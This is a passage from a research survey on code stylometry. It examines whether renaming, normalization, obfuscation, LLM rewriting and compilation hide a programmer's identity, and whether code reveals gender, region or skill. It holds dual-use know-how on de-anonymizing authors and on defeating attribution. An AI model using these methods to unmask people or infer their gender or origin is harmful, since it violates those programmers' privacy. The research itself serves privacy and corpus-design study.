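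In *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, Ravich and Fire (2026) ran a larger test on working code. They trained a verifier on two decades of changes to the Linux kernel and tested it on 672 programmers who were not in the training data. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the verifier rates a random same-author pair as more alike than a random different-author pair. Random guessing scores 0.5. The verifier scored 0.907 from code alone, 0.931 from the messages that programmers attach to their changes, and 0.932 from both. Deleting the messages would therefore remove the stronger clue but leave the verifier with most of its ability to tell authors apart.

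Ravich and Fire had already replaced numbers and web addresses in the code with placeholders. Their training method can also draw each batch from one part of the kernel, so that the model cannot separate authors by subject alone. However, they sampled the test pairs by author, not subject, so part of the 0.907 may reflect who works on which driver. To the extent that the score reflects style, the verifier learned how programmers tend to differ and applied this to programmers it had not seen in training, which is a small case of aggregate human modelling.

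### What a high score establishes

Suppose a classifier trained and tested on canonicalized code identifies authors far more accurately than chance. If the author labels are correct and the test files were not used in training, then I(A;X), the information a program carries about its author, is greater than zero. The canonicalizer has therefore not provided individual anonymity, even if its rules look thorough.

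The classifier's score does not show which clues to authorship survived the rewriting. Some may come from what a program does rather than how its author writes code. These clues matter in a test of anonymity, because someone could still use them to trace the program to its author. A test of whether the rewriting rules removed programmers' habits has to exclude them, by comparing authors who work on similar software and holding out whole projects for testing.

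An inflated benchmark can also make canonicalization look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 contestants each begin every file with a personal block of macros, and a classifier identifies them 95% of the time, mostly from these blocks. The canonicalizer expands the macros and deletes unused definitions, and a new classifier scores 45%, a fall of 50 percentage points. On working code without such blocks, the same canonicalizer might reduce accuracy only from 50% to 45%, because the habits that identified those authors were already in the code's structure. Subject words such as `wallet` and `invoice` also exaggerate the fall, because they raise the original score and disappear with renaming.

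The change in score can also understate how much identifying information a canonicalizer removes. When many clues are each enough to identify an author, a canonicalizer can remove most of them without lowering a score of 98%. A researcher can reduce both problems by removing shared blocks before measuring the original score, using the same split before and after canonicalization, and including enough authors to keep the original score well below 100%.

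Holding out whole projects also has a weakness, because the classifier may not identify authors well enough, even in the original code, for a before-and-after comparison to be informative. Watson's classifier barely beat equal guessing on Ethereum with the original code, including names and layout. If it did no better after canonicalization, we would learn almost nothing about the canonicalizer.

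## What happens when the classifier is retrained on canonicalized code

Researchers test canonicalized code with two kinds of classifier, which they call attackers, a term from security research for somebody trying to unmask a programmer. A fixed attacker is trained only on original code, then used to identify who wrote canonicalized code. A retrained attacker is trained on canonicalized code, so it can learn whatever clues survived. Fixed attackers usually score much lower, which can make a canonicalizer look more thorough than it is. An AI system trained on a canonicalized corpus resembles the retrained attacker, because it learns only from rewritten code.

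In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) trained a random forest on layout features alone. It identified 27.5% of the programmers, but only 4.5% after the researchers ran the test files through a formatter. They concluded that layout clues are trivial to defeat. That is true for a classifier that was not trained on formatted code, but the experiment does not show how much layout information remains for a classifier trained on formatted code.

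### Four treatments and two attackers

Horlboge and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker. They used 240 C programs by 30 contestants in the Google Code Jam contests of 2012 to 2014, and 1,284 C files by 81 developers from 391 GitHub repositories. To make sure the author labels were right, they kept only GitHub files in which one person had written at least 90% of the lines. For testing, they held out one contest task at a time, and one whole repository per developer.

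The researchers used the random forest of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues and the neural network of Abuhamad and colleagues. After they had expanded macros, deleted comments and run a formatter, but before any further treatment, the forest named the right author for 69% of the contest files and the network for 75%. On GitHub code, the figures were 28% and 35%. Their versions of the two classifiers scored 90% and 88% on an older set of C++ contest programs, so implementation errors are unlikely to explain the lower figures.

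They then tried four treatments. The first was normalization, which applies their 13 rewriting rules for C. The second was style imitation, a method by Quiring and colleagues that tries small rewrites, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, until a classifier predicts the wrong author. The other two were obfuscators, tools that make code hard for people to read. Stunnix scrambles names, numbers and strings but leaves the structure alone. Tigress also merges functions, inserts random code, translates the result into instructions for an invented processor, and adds an interpreter to run them.

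For the fixed attacker, the researchers trained both classifiers on untreated code and treated only the test files. For the retrained attacker, the training data depended on the treatment. Normalization and imitation are easy to overlook, so the researchers trained the classifiers on the original and treated versions of every training file, and the test set contained both versions too. Obfuscation is easy to spot, so they trained the classifiers on obfuscated code only.

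| Treatment | Fixed attacker | Retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Lower accuracy on contest code, slightly lower on GitHub code | Over 50% on contest code, over 30% on GitHub code |
| Style imitation | Lower accuracy on contest code, no protection on GitHub code | Over 50% and over 30% |
| Stunnix | Weaker effect, only a few percentage points on GitHub code | Over 50% and over 30% |
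| Tigress | No better than guessing on either dataset | Up to 24% and up to 8% (chance: about 3% and 1%) |

### Why normalization seemed to work

Suppose a tree in the random forest checks whether a file contains the word `small` more than twice, because one contestant often uses that name. After renaming, no file contains it. The fixed attacker still runs the check but gets the same result for every file, so it no longer recognises that contestant. A forest trained on renamed files would not include the check, because its result never varies. It would use checks that still separate the authors, such as whether a function calls itself or which library function prints the result.

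A fixed attacker can fail either because canonicalization removed the information or because the code now differs from the code it was trained on. For normalization, the second reason seems to have been the main one. Horlboge and colleagues explain that normalization and imitation change only particular aspects of the code, so retraining can make up for the changes.

In some cases, the retrained classifiers did better than they had on untreated code. On GitHub code, the random forest had scored 28% before treatment, and the retrained classifiers scored above 30% under every treatment except Tigress. Canonicalization cannot add information about an author, because the canonicalizer's only input is the program, but it can remove variation that had made classification harder. For normalization and imitation, the doubled training set may also have helped.

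The mixed test set makes the normalization result harder to apply to a corpus of only canonicalized files. An average accuracy of 50% could come from 70% on the originals and 30% on the normalized versions. The Stunnix result is easier to interpret because the classifiers learned only from scrambled code. Even with random names, they identified more than half of the contest files and almost a third of the GitHub files.

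### Normalization as an aid to attribution

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, used normalization for the opposite purpose, to identify programmers who disguise their style. Quiring and colleagues' imitation method can make 42 kinds of rewrite, and Wang's team built a normalizer that cancels out 35 of them by always choosing the same option. For instance, it turns every `for` loop into a `while` loop and every integer type into the longest one. It repeats this until no rule applies, which must eventually happen because each step lowers a count, such as the number of `for` loops. After normalization, an original program and its disguised version are nearly the same.

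The researchers trained and tested their classifiers only on normalized code, so the classifiers were retrained attackers. The dataset had 1,632 C++ programs by 204 contestants, and the researchers again held out one of the eight tasks at a time.

| Test code | Forest, no normalization | Forest, normalized | Network, no normalization | Network, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 90.4% | 76.1% | 88.4% | 78.7% |
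| Disguised with all 42 rewrites | 0.8% | 70.2% | 0.9% | 71.5% |

The top row shows how much accuracy a retrained attacker loses when code is canonicalized. The 35 rules reduced accuracy by 10 to 14 percentage points, but it remained more than 150 times chance. The normalizer does not rename variables or functions, so the classifiers could still use names. When the researchers disguised the code using only the seven rewrites that the normalizer ignores, most of which involve names, accuracy fell to 37% for the forest and 50% for the network. The classifiers were fixed attackers against these seven rewrites, because their training code had not been disguised this way.

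Wang and colleagues also derived the best accuracy that any classifier can reach on normalized code. For each normalized form f, it can do no better than to name the author a who most often produces that form:

best accuracy = Σ_f max_a P(author = a and form = f)

Suppose Ann and Ben write the same number of programs, which are identical except that Ann uses `for` and Ben uses `while`. A classifier can always tell who wrote each program. If a canonicalizer turns all loops into `while`, only one form remains and the best possible accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Now suppose that Ann and Ben also print their results with different library functions, which the canonicalizer leaves alone. Two forms remain, so the best possible accuracy is still 100%. A classifier trained on the original code that had learned to look only at the loops would attribute every program to Ben and score 50%, but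 one retrained on the canonicalized code could learn to use the printing functions instead.

A rule that merges more forms can lower this limit but never raise it. In practice, though, normalization can expose people who tried to hide their identity. If a programmer contributed disguised code under a pseudonym, normalizing the corpus might undo the disguise.

### The clues that survived Tigress

Tigress gave the best protection of the four treatments, yet the retrained attacker still did six to seven times better than chance. To find out why, Horlboge and colleagues needed to know which parts of a program revealed its author. Highlighting the important parts of the obfuscated code did not help, because nobody could read them.

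They therefore developed a method called occlusion analysis. They removed one segment of the original program, obfuscated the rest and ran the classifier again, repeating this for every segment to see which ones matter. If the classifier's confidence in the true author drops from 0.40 to 0.25, for example, the missing segment has a relevance of 0.15. They removed either single lines or slices, where a slice is all the statements that influence a chosen result. Removing a single line pinpoints a clue but often leaves invalid code, while removing a slice keeps the code valid but often takes out a large part of the program.

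By examining the relevant segments in the contest code, they found four kinds of clue that survive at least some of the treatments:

- **Text strings.** Normalization and imitation do not touch them, and Stunnix only rewrites them as hexadecimal codes. Tigress replaces each string with a routine that builds it when the program runs, but the size of the routine still reflects the string's length.
- **Included headers.** These are files that declare library functions, and an author's choice of them shows which libraries the author prefers. Tigress copies the contents of each header into the program, which confuses a human reader but is just as distinctive to a classifier.
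- **Library calls.** Tigress hides the names of library functions by calling them through their memory addresses, but it still has to state the types of their arguments. The functions `abs` and `close` both take one integer and return another, so they ought to look alike. However, Tigress copies the declarations from the headers, where the argument of `abs` has the name `__x` and that of `close` the name `filedes`.
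- **Program structure.** The general organization of a program survives every treatment except Tigress.

The researchers then removed the clues that Tigress had left. They padded all strings to a minimum length and deleted empty functions that Tigress had inserted. They included every standard C header in every program, and added at least one call to each library function that appeared anywhere in the dataset. They also reduced the declarations of hidden functions to the bare types. When retrained again, the random forest scored 7.1% and the neural network 5.8%, or about 17 and 14 of the 240 files, where guessing would get eight right.

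Horlboge and colleagues refuse to call this a general solution. They could inspect the two classifiers they wanted to defeat and keep changing the code until both failed, whereas a programmer trying to stay anonymous knows neither the classifier nor its training data. They also prove that no method can guarantee anonymity against every possible classifier. They removed the clues only from the contest dataset, whose eight small tasks need few library functions. Adding a call to every library function in a corpus of millions of files would be impractical.

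A corpus builder is better placed than a programmer trying to hide their identity, because the builder can train as many classifiers as the budget allows. But the AI system that learns from the corpus will be a different and probably much stronger learner than the classifiers used for tuning, so their final scores understate how much human information it could find. The builder should keep some classifiers out of tuning and use them only for a final test.

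Tigress would be a poor canonicalizer because it adds random code instead of producing a standard form. A system meant to learn programming would also have to understand an invented processor to find out what each program does.

### Rewriting with language models

A language model could in principle rewrite a whole program in a single style, including the structure and library calls that fixed rules don't change. In an early trial, Horlboge and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to change the style of their contest programs, but 11% of the results were not valid code, and another 37% crashed or behaved differently from the original. The researchers stopped there and did not test whether a classifier could still identify who wrote the programs.

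Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten Java samples to disguise, using eight prompting methods. Their random forest, which scored 95% on ordinary code, failed to recognise 24% of GPT-3.5's versions and 29% of GPT-4's. Translating the code into C++ and back worked best, with 35% of versions unrecognised. They did not retrain the classifier, so these figures may overstate the protection. Its labels were also repositories instead of people, so it could rely on a project's subject and vocabulary. Of the 80 versions they compiled and tested, 46 worked, and only eight of those also went unrecognised. Many of the versions that did not work failed to compile because the model had changed a class name, a function name or a data type.

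Another experiment suggests that a language model draws programs towards a few styles. In *Attributing ChatGPT-Transformed Synthetic Code*, Choi, Alkinoon and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite solutions to contest tasks from three years, using one set per year by a contestant and one by ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT rewrote each program 50 times from the original and 50 times in a chain, where each version was the input for the next. A fixed attacker trained on 204 contestants then assigned an author to each of the 1,600 versions per year. For 2017, it attributed 77% of them to a single contestant. Chains produced fewer apparent styles than repeated rewrites of the original. For the 2018 contestant's programs, the averages were 3.8 and 9.6 styles per task, respectively.

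This looks like canonicalization but may not be, because a fixed attacker can only output one of its 204 labels and may give the same label to programs that differ in ways it did not learn to detect. The researchers trained new classifiers on the rewritten code, but only to recognise ChatGPT's output, which one classifier distinguished from human code with up to 93% accuracy. With a single human author per year, they could not have tested whether the rewritten code still revealed who wrote the original.

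Stronger models rewrite code more thoroughly. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) tests whether a watermark, a pattern hidden in a program's free choices, survives when a language model rewrites the code. GPT-4.1 and three other strong models made their own choices of names, operators and structure. GPT-3.5 often left some variables untouched, or rearranged the control flow but kept the names. The detector still found the watermark in some of these files. It looks for a known pattern and does not learn from the rewritten code, so it too is a fixed attacker. The test also had no author labels, and an author's habits can extend to choices that the watermark does not use, such as the algorithm.

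Research on prose has the same gap. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) defines the "erasure rate" of messages rewritten by an AI assistant as the drop, in percentage points, in the accuracy of a classifier trained on each author's original writing. By definition, the rate applies only to a classifier that has not been retrained on rewritten messages. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemini 4 Argon paraphrase texts to hide their authors, then asked Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 who had written them. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy, least of all for stories and papers, and authors very familiar to the models remained easier to identify. The researchers did not retrain either model on paraphrased text. Such models can also use a text's subject matter, which a faithful paraphrase has to keep.

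None of these experiments trained a classifier to recognise the original authors in rewritten work. To do so for code, researchers could use one model and one prompt to rewrite programs by many authors. They would discard versions that fail the original program's tests, then train the classifier on some tasks or projects and test it on others.

A good result on that test would still not make the corpus suitable for a no-model-of-humans design, because a language model can add human information while it removes an author's style. In an example from Choi, Alkinoon and colleagues, the original program calculates a speed from variables called `d`, `n`, `x` and `y`. One of ChatGPT's versions calls them `maxDistance`, `numHorses`, `horsePosition` and `horseSpeed`. Nothing in the original mentions horses, so the model presumably recognised the contest task. If it renamed everyone's variables this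 way, the authors would become harder to tell apart, but a learner could find out more about what people do with horses. A corpus builder who uses a language model should therefore run an ordinary renaming tool afterwards, so that `numHorses` becomes something like `var_1`.

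## Whether authors can be identified from compiled code

Compilation is the most thorough form of canonicalization in everyday use, especially when developers also optimize and strip the binary. Researchers disagree about how well a classifier can identify the author of a compiled program. Two groups applied nearly the same method to similar contest programs by 100 people, where guessing would be 1% accurate. The first group reported 96% accuracy and the second reported 63%.

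### From machine code to features

In an early attempt, Rosenblum, Zhu and Miller (*Who Wrote This Code?*, 2011) trained a classifier on compiled programs from Google Code Jam. They counted sequences of up to three instructions, calls to library functions, and small pieces of the control flow graph (a map of the order in which blocks of instructions can run). They kept the 1,900 features with the most mutual information with the author. Accuracy was 77% with 20 candidates and 51% with 191. It was only 38% on projects by 20 students from an operating systems course, but the students had each written fewer programs and often built on code the course supplied.

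The researchers also learned a measure of stylistic similarity from 30 programmers' code and used it to group programs by ten others. This raised the score for how well the groups matched the authors from 0.51 to 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match. Compiled code therefore retains some information about how programmers differ in general, as well as about the styles of particular programmers.

Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018) reached much higher accuracy in *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*. They adapted the 2015 source code classifier, which several of them had built, by turning machine code back into something like source code.

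Caliskan and colleagues start with two disassemblers, tools that translate machine code into readable instructions. Radare2 parses the layout of an executable file, so it can also extract function names, text strings and the control flow graph. Ndisasm decodes the whole file as instructions, including the names, text and tables that make up much of it. The researchers knew this would produce errors, but thought a statistical classifier might work despite them.

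The Hex-Rays decompiler then reconstructs C-like code from the program. This code is much longer than the original, about 900 lines for a 70-line contest entry. A parser that tolerates faulty code converts the decompiled code into syntax trees, and the researchers count words and tree nodes much as they would for source code.

For 900 programs by 100 contestants, this produced about 705,000 features. A random forest using all of them identified the author only slightly more than 30% of the time, perhaps because its trees were often built from features that were zero for nearly every program. Selecting features by information gain left fewer than 2,000 and raised accuracy to 90%. A second filter, which favours features that predict the author without duplicating one another, left 53 and raised accuracy to 96%.

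As in the 2015 study, the researchers held out one contest task at a time. They compiled the training and test programs in the same way, because the random forest classifier might otherwise learn to detect the compiler instead of the author. The classifier was therefore a retrained attacker, meaning that it was trained on code transformed in the same way as the test code.

### Accuracy after optimization, stripping and obfuscation

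With 600 candidates, the forest was still right 83% of the time, compared with 0.17% for guessing. With only one training program for each of 100 authors, accuracy was 65%. These figures come from the published paper. A 2016 preprint by Caliskan-Islam, Yamaguchi and colleagues with the same title gives lower figures for some tests, including 92% instead of 96% for 100 authors.

All of these programs were unoptimized and still contained their symbols, the names of functions and other items that a compiler stores in the file. Accuracy for 100 authors fell to 93% at the first of GCC's three main optimization levels and to 89% at the other two. Stripping the symbols from the unoptimized programs lowered accuracy much more, by 24 percentage points to about 72%. The names of shared library functions remain even after stripping, because the operating system needs them to load the program.

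The researchers also used Obfuscator-LLVM, a tool that replaces instructions with equivalent ones, adds false branches and flattens the control flow graph. After they retrained the forest on obfuscated programs, it identified the correct author 88% of the time.

The researchers analyzed the optimized, stripped and obfuscated programs using features they had selected on unoptimized programs with symbols. They note that selecting new features might have raised accuracy, so these figures may understate how well an attacker with a fully retrained model could identify authors.

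The method also worked on some ordinary software, with 65% accuracy for 50 programmers with code on GitHub. Every project had a single author, so the project's topic may have helped identify the programmer.

### Why a style might survive

Decompiled code often looks quite different from the original. In *On the Feasibility of Malware Authorship Attribution*, Alrabaee, Shirani and colleagues (2017) describe a function whose source has one `switch` statement, one `if` and two variables. The decompiled version has no `switch`, at least four `if` statements, two jumps and four variables. They conclude that features from decompiled code can be misleading.

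But a feature can still be useful after compilation changes it. If a compiler always turns a `switch` into the same pattern of comparisons and jumps, that pattern still shows that the programmer used one. Caliskan and colleagues tested for such indirect traces by training a random forest to predict each of the 150 most informative source code features from the decompiled code.

They then compared the predicted features with the real ones using cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers u and v, this is

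cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u as a vector. It is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they have no non-zero entries in common. Features taken directly from the decompiled code had an average similarity of 0.35 to those of the source. The predicted features scored 0.81.

Individual features were much harder to recover. The correlation between predicted and real values averaged 0.32 and ranged from −0.12 to 0.69. Caliskan and colleagues conclude that the features together still preserve a transformed version of the original style.

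The 0.81 is weaker evidence than it looks. Contest programs have a lot in common, so a predictor that ignored the compiled program and always returned the average source features might also score well. The researchers report no such baseline. The correlations are better evidence, because a constant prediction cannot correlate with anything. They suggest that the source features can be partly recovered from the compiled program.

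### The replication

In *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*, Ali, Bilgis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the original team's published code. The original dataset was unavailable for privacy reasons, so they built a similar one from Code Jam entries from 2008 to 2020. They found 801 contestants who had solved the same nine tasks, and could compile all nine programs for 647 of them. From these 647, they drew four or five random groups each of 20, 50 and 100 authors.

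Average accuracy was 82% for 20 authors, 73% for 50 and 63% for 100. The original study reported 99% for 20 and 96% for 100. Accuracy also varied between groups of the same size, from 70% to 89% for 20 authors. Stripping reduced the 20-author average to 58%, the same 24-point drop as in the original study.

To find out what the classifier relied on, Ali and colleagues examined ten authors, five it had identified with high confidence and five it had misidentified. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction, to list the ten most important features for each author. The lists contained 64 different features. Of these, 33 came from ndisasm, and 29 of those 33 came from parts of the file that contain no instructions.

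This happens because the same byte can stand for a letter or an instruction. The letter "c" is stored as the number 99, which is also the code for `arpl`, an instruction that ordinary programs rarely use. When ndisasm reaches a list of names, it decodes the letters as odd instructions, and the classifier counts them. Ali and colleagues became suspicious when they saw `arpl` and other rare instructions among the top features.

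Six of the 29 features came from source file names, which the compiler had copied into the symbol table. These names included the contestants' usernames, so the classifier could identify authors partly by username. Other features came from library function names, text such as an output file's name, and numbers that record positions within the file.

Only the usernames are clearly a mistake in the experiment. A contestant who redirects a program's input with `freopen` leaves the function's name in the file, which is a real clue to the author even if ndisasm misreads it as instructions. It is weak evidence about whether style survives in the instructions themselves, but a learner could use it if the corpus still contained the name.

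Ali and colleagues then repeated the 20-author tests with ndisasm limited to the part of the file that contains instructions. They left the other tools unchanged.

| Compiler optimization | Whole file | ndisasm limited to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 68% |
| Level 1 | 81% | 57% |
| Level 2 | 79% | 54% |
| Level 3 | 80% | 54% |
| For small size | 80% | 56% |

With the original method, optimization made almost no difference, presumably because it leaves most names and strings unchanged. When ndisasm was limited to instructions, optimization lowered accuracy by as much as 14 points. In the original study, optimization lowered accuracy only from 96% to 89%, possibly for the same reason, since 35 of the 53 selected features came from ndisasm.

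### What might explain the gap

The misread bytes do not explain why the replication scored so much lower than the original. They also raised the replication's score, which would presumably have been below 63% without them. Ali and colleagues suggest that differences in both the programs and the tools may have contributed to the gap.

One known difference between the two studies is feature selection. The published code contained only the first of the two filters, so the replication did not use the second. Ali and colleagues also found that 53 features worked poorly and used 200 instead. In the original study, however, the second filter added only about six points, far less than the 33-point gap.

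The later contest years are an unlikely explanation, because accuracy also fell notably when Ali and colleagues tested a small sample of entries from 2008 to 2014, the original period. The random choice of authors is also an unlikely explanation, at least within their pool, because the results for groups of 100 had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points.

The original programs might have contained more identifying text, such as usernames in file names, but nobody outside the original team can check this. Caliskan and colleagues applied their 53 features to 100 new contestants, without selecting features again, and accuracy was 96%. This result weighs against usernames as the explanation, because a feature that matched one person's username would have been useless for new people. However, the new programs could also have had usernames in their file names, and a feature that counts a common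 pair of letters would still help tell those names apart.

Alrabaee and colleagues had already struggled to reproduce the high accuracies at scale. They ran an earlier version of the Caliskan method on up to 1,000 contestants, and its accuracy fell to about 20% with more than 700. The published Caliskan paper reports 83% for 600. They also found that many of the top-ranked features were unrelated to style, such as numbers in the labels that a disassembler gives to functions whose names it does not know.

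The results from Alrabaee and colleagues differ even more for obfuscated code. With 50 authors, flattening the control flow graph reduced their method's score from 0.79 to 0.24, while Caliskan and colleagues had reported 88% after all three of Obfuscator-LLVM's changes. Caliskan and colleagues retrained their classifier on obfuscated programs, but Alrabaee and colleagues do not say whether they did the same. If they did not, that would account for much of the difference.

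### What the two studies support together

Both main studies indicate that compilation alone does not make contest programmers anonymous. The replication's lowest average accuracy, 54% for 20 authors, was still more than ten times chance. After stripping, accuracy was 72% for 100 authors in one study and 58% for 20 in the other. The poster *Atoms of Style* similarly concluded that some aspects of style remain after compilation but are fewer and less distinctive.

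The size of the effect is much less certain. The 96% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much style survives in instructions, because neither study completely isolated the instructions. Even in the replication's restricted test, radare2 and the decompiler could use information from the rest of the file, including the names of called functions.

Neither study tested programs that were both optimized and stripped, the form a corpus builder would most likely use. Accuracy on such programs could be well below the figures for optimization or stripping alone. On the other hand, both studies used random forests with hand-designed features, and a large neural network might find clues that these features miss.

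A corpus builder should therefore test on optimized, stripped programs with neutral file names, and retrain the classifier on them from scratch, including feature selection. It would help to run the test twice, once on the whole file and once on the instructions alone. The instructions-only result would show how much of the signal lies in the code, but the whole-file result would matter more for anonymity because the corpus has to keep its text strings.

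Contest programs also differ from most software, which often has several authors. *OCEAN* (2024) introduces a method for compiled C and C++ that doesn't need a fixed list of candidate authors. It uses a project's edit history to work out who wrote each line, then links the lines to the compiled output. Such labels would let researchers test authorship identification on software closer to what a real corpus contains.

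### Traces of the compiler

Machine code also carries traces of the tools that produced it, even in very simple operations. In one small loop, GCC 4.4 sets a variable to zero with `mov eax,0x0` and adds one with `add eax,0x1`, while Intel's compiler uses `xor edx,edx` and `inc edx`.

This example comes from *Recovering the Toolchain Provenance of Binary Code*, in which Rosenblum, Miller and Zhu (2011) trained classifiers to detect such differences. They compiled 175 C, C++ and Fortran programs with several versions of the GCC, Intel and Microsoft compilers, producing about 955,000 functions. The classifiers used only the instructions and the control flow graph, so stripping would not have affected them much.

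A classifier given a single function identified the right compiler family, out of three, 98.7% of the time. It distinguished low from high optimization 97.1% of the time. It identified the exact version, out of nine, only 61.6% of the time, partly because some versions produce nearly the same code. The 2003 and 2008 versions of Microsoft's compiler produced bit-for-bit identical code for up to 70% of functions. Accuracy improved when the classifier also used neighbouring functions, which usually come from the same compiler. One such classifier made no errors on 84% of the test programs.

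A compiler's version gives a rough date for the build, and the choice of compiler may reflect the user's employer, operating system or budget. If contributors compile their own programs, an authorship classifier could use these clues as well as coding style, which would make it hard to tell how much of its score comes from style.

The toolchain can also make authors harder to identify. Alrabaee and colleagues found that the 2011 authorship method scored 0.55 on programs compiled with Apple's Xcode but only 0.15 with GCC. They attribute this to the many functions that GCC adds, which the method could not distinguish from the programmer's own. In *Binary Code Multi-Author Identification in Multi-Toolchain Scenarios*, Meng and Miller note that earlier tests on programs with several authors had all used a single toolchain, so they did not show how well the methods work across compilers.

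Compiling the whole corpus in the same way removes most of these traces, but only where the builder has the source code. Programs available only in compiled form would keep theirs, as would precompiled libraries. The programming language can also leave a trace, and languages tend to have their own communities of programmers. Rosenblum and colleagues could identify the source language with more than 95% accuracy. Using one compiler for C, C++ and Fortran would not necessarily make their functions look alike.

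### Authorship in intermediate code

Intermediate code would be convenient for a training corpus because it is more uniform than source code and easier to learn from than machine code. However, no one appears to have published a test of whether a classifier can identify human authors from LLVM's intermediate code.

The closest work concerns programs written by language models. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) had 20 models write 50,000 programs and trained classifiers to identify which model wrote each one. The best classifier was right 88.5% of the time with all 20 models as candidates. Accuracy remained high after tools removed comments and spacing or shortened names. The dataset includes an intermediate form of every program, but the main accuracy figures are for JavaScript text. A model can supply thousands of labelled samples and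 may write more consistently than a person, so these results are weak evidence about identifying human authors.

Still, the results for machine code set a minimum, because anyone with the intermediate code could finish the compilation with the same settings and run a classifier on the result. If A is the author, then

I(A; intermediate code) ≥ I(A; machine code)

Authors are therefore at least as identifiable from intermediate code as from the machine code compiled from it. The studies above used GCC, so their accuracies do not carry over exactly to LLVM, but the inequality applies to any compiler.

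Researchers could use existing data to measure how much more the intermediate code reveals, which is still an open question. They could compile the same contest programs with LLVM, save the code before optimization, after optimization and as machine code, and train a new classifier on each version. They would first need to remove the source file's name, which LLVM normally records at the top of its intermediate code, or they could repeat the mistake with the usernames.

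## Predicting gender, region and skill from code

Code that no longer identifies its author may still reveal the author's country or level of skill. Researchers can check this with a trait predictor, which assigns each program to one of a few large groups of people, often two, rather than to an individual author. With two equally common groups, even a perfect prediction provides only one bit of information per program.

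A classifier that predicts gender, region or skill needs to be tested on programs by people who are absent from the training data. Otherwise it can identify people from their other programs and output the label it learned for them, without having learned anything that members of the group share. An authorship classifier instead needs each author to appear in both the training and the test data, because it can only identify authors whose code it was trained on.

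Groups can differ on average even if their members overlap almost completely, so a difference in averages does not guarantee that a predictor will work. For example, if 55% of programmers in one state and 45% in another leave out a certain space, a guess based on that space is right only 55% of the time. *Geographic Variation in Stack Overflow Code Quality* (Zolduoarrati, Licorish and Stanger, 2026) compared the average quality of code that people in different US states had posted on Stack Overflow. Code from California had a moderate number of readability and reliability problems, while code from Maine had fewer reliability and performance problems. Most of the readability problems in the study involved white space, and a formatter would fix them.

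### The early Lethbridge studies

Jacqueline Rice and her students at the University of Lethbridge in Canada have published a series of studies on gender and region, looking in code for the kinds of social variation that linguists find in speech. In *Sociolinguistics and Programming* (2015), Naz and Rice classified 100 C++ programs by the gender of the students who wrote them, which they knew from a survey. Women wrote half of the programs. Naz and Rice removed white space and some comments, then counted 50 features such as keywords, operators and loops. They tested each program with a classifier trained on the other 99. The best of three methods was right for 39 of the women's programs and 33 of the men's, or 72% overall.

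Only 19 women took part, so many of the 50 programs by women must have shared an author. When the researchers held out one program, others by the same woman often remained in the training data. The best method was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a program the label of the programs it most resembles. Those are likely to include others by the same student. Naz and Rice acknowledge that their data may reflect the styles of particular women, so the 72% accuracy could come partly from recognising individuals. It also has a margin of error of about nine points, because the test used only 100 programs.

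Rafee (2017), in *Computer Program Categorization with Machine Learning*, used 100 programs from Lethbridge and 60 from universities in Bangladesh. Rafee thought keywords and operators depend too much on the task, and instead used 15 measures such as the numbers of blank lines, comments and functions. The classifier predicted gender with 83.1% accuracy, but it also received the programmer's country as an input. Without the country, the same method was 70.6% accurate, which better measures what the code reveals.

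Rafee's classifiers also distinguished Canadian from Bangladeshi programs with 92.5% accuracy. However, the Canadian programs were coursework, while the Bangladeshi students submitted theirs through an online survey. The two groups may have submitted different kinds of programs, which would make them easier to tell apart regardless of the students' coding habits.

*Classification of computer programming contest programs* (Zinnat, 2021) reports the highest accuracy for gender, using C++ programs from a contest website. The features described each program's length, branching, operators and operands (the names and values that operators act on). Accuracy for gender was 91.7% when the programmers had solved the same problems and 86.4% when they had solved different ones, while accuracy for region was 75.2%. A later study applied similar features to a larger collection of contest programs and reached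 only 61% for gender, so the earlier figures may be due in large part to the particular sample.

### A study of 700,000 programs

That later study is a doctoral thesis from the same university, Abdullah's *Investigating the Impact of Programming Styles to Improve Code Quality* (2025). Abdullah collected 626,706 C++ programs from GitHub and 116,379 from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The GitHub programs were files of 500 to 1,000 characters from projects owned by individuals. The Codeforces programs were solutions to 50 problems of equal difficulty. After discarding programs that could not be analysed or lacked information about who wrote them, Abdullah drew a dataset for each trait with equal numbers of programs in each class.

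Abdullah then compared two kinds of classifier. The first was a random forest that received twelve software metrics for each program. Four are counts of lines of code, blank lines, comments and executable statements. One is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through the code. Five are Halstead metrics, which combine counts of operators and operands. The last two are overall scores for maintainability and quality, calculated from the others.

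The second classifier was BERT, a language model trained mostly on ordinary prose. Abdullah fine-tuned it on the source text itself. With 110 million parameters, BERT is tiny by current standards, so a newer model might detect patterns that it missed.

| Trait | Source | Random forest on metrics | BERT on source text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | GitHub | 66.4% | 82.2% |
| Gender | Codeforces | 61.3% | 76.9% |
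| Region | GitHub | 76.8% | 89.4% |
| Region | Codeforces | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Skill | Codeforces | 58.6% | 74.5% |

Guessing would score 50% on every row. Abdullah concludes that gender, region and skill all influence how people write code. The classifiers could predict the labels, but the way Abdullah built the datasets means there could be other explanations for the scores.

### The same people in training and test data

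Abdullah split the programs into training and test sets at random, without keeping each person's programs together. On Codeforces, 21,249 people wrote 80,177 of the programs, almost four each. If someone has four programs and a fifth of all programs go into the test set, each of that person's test programs has a 99% chance of having at least one of the other three in the training data.

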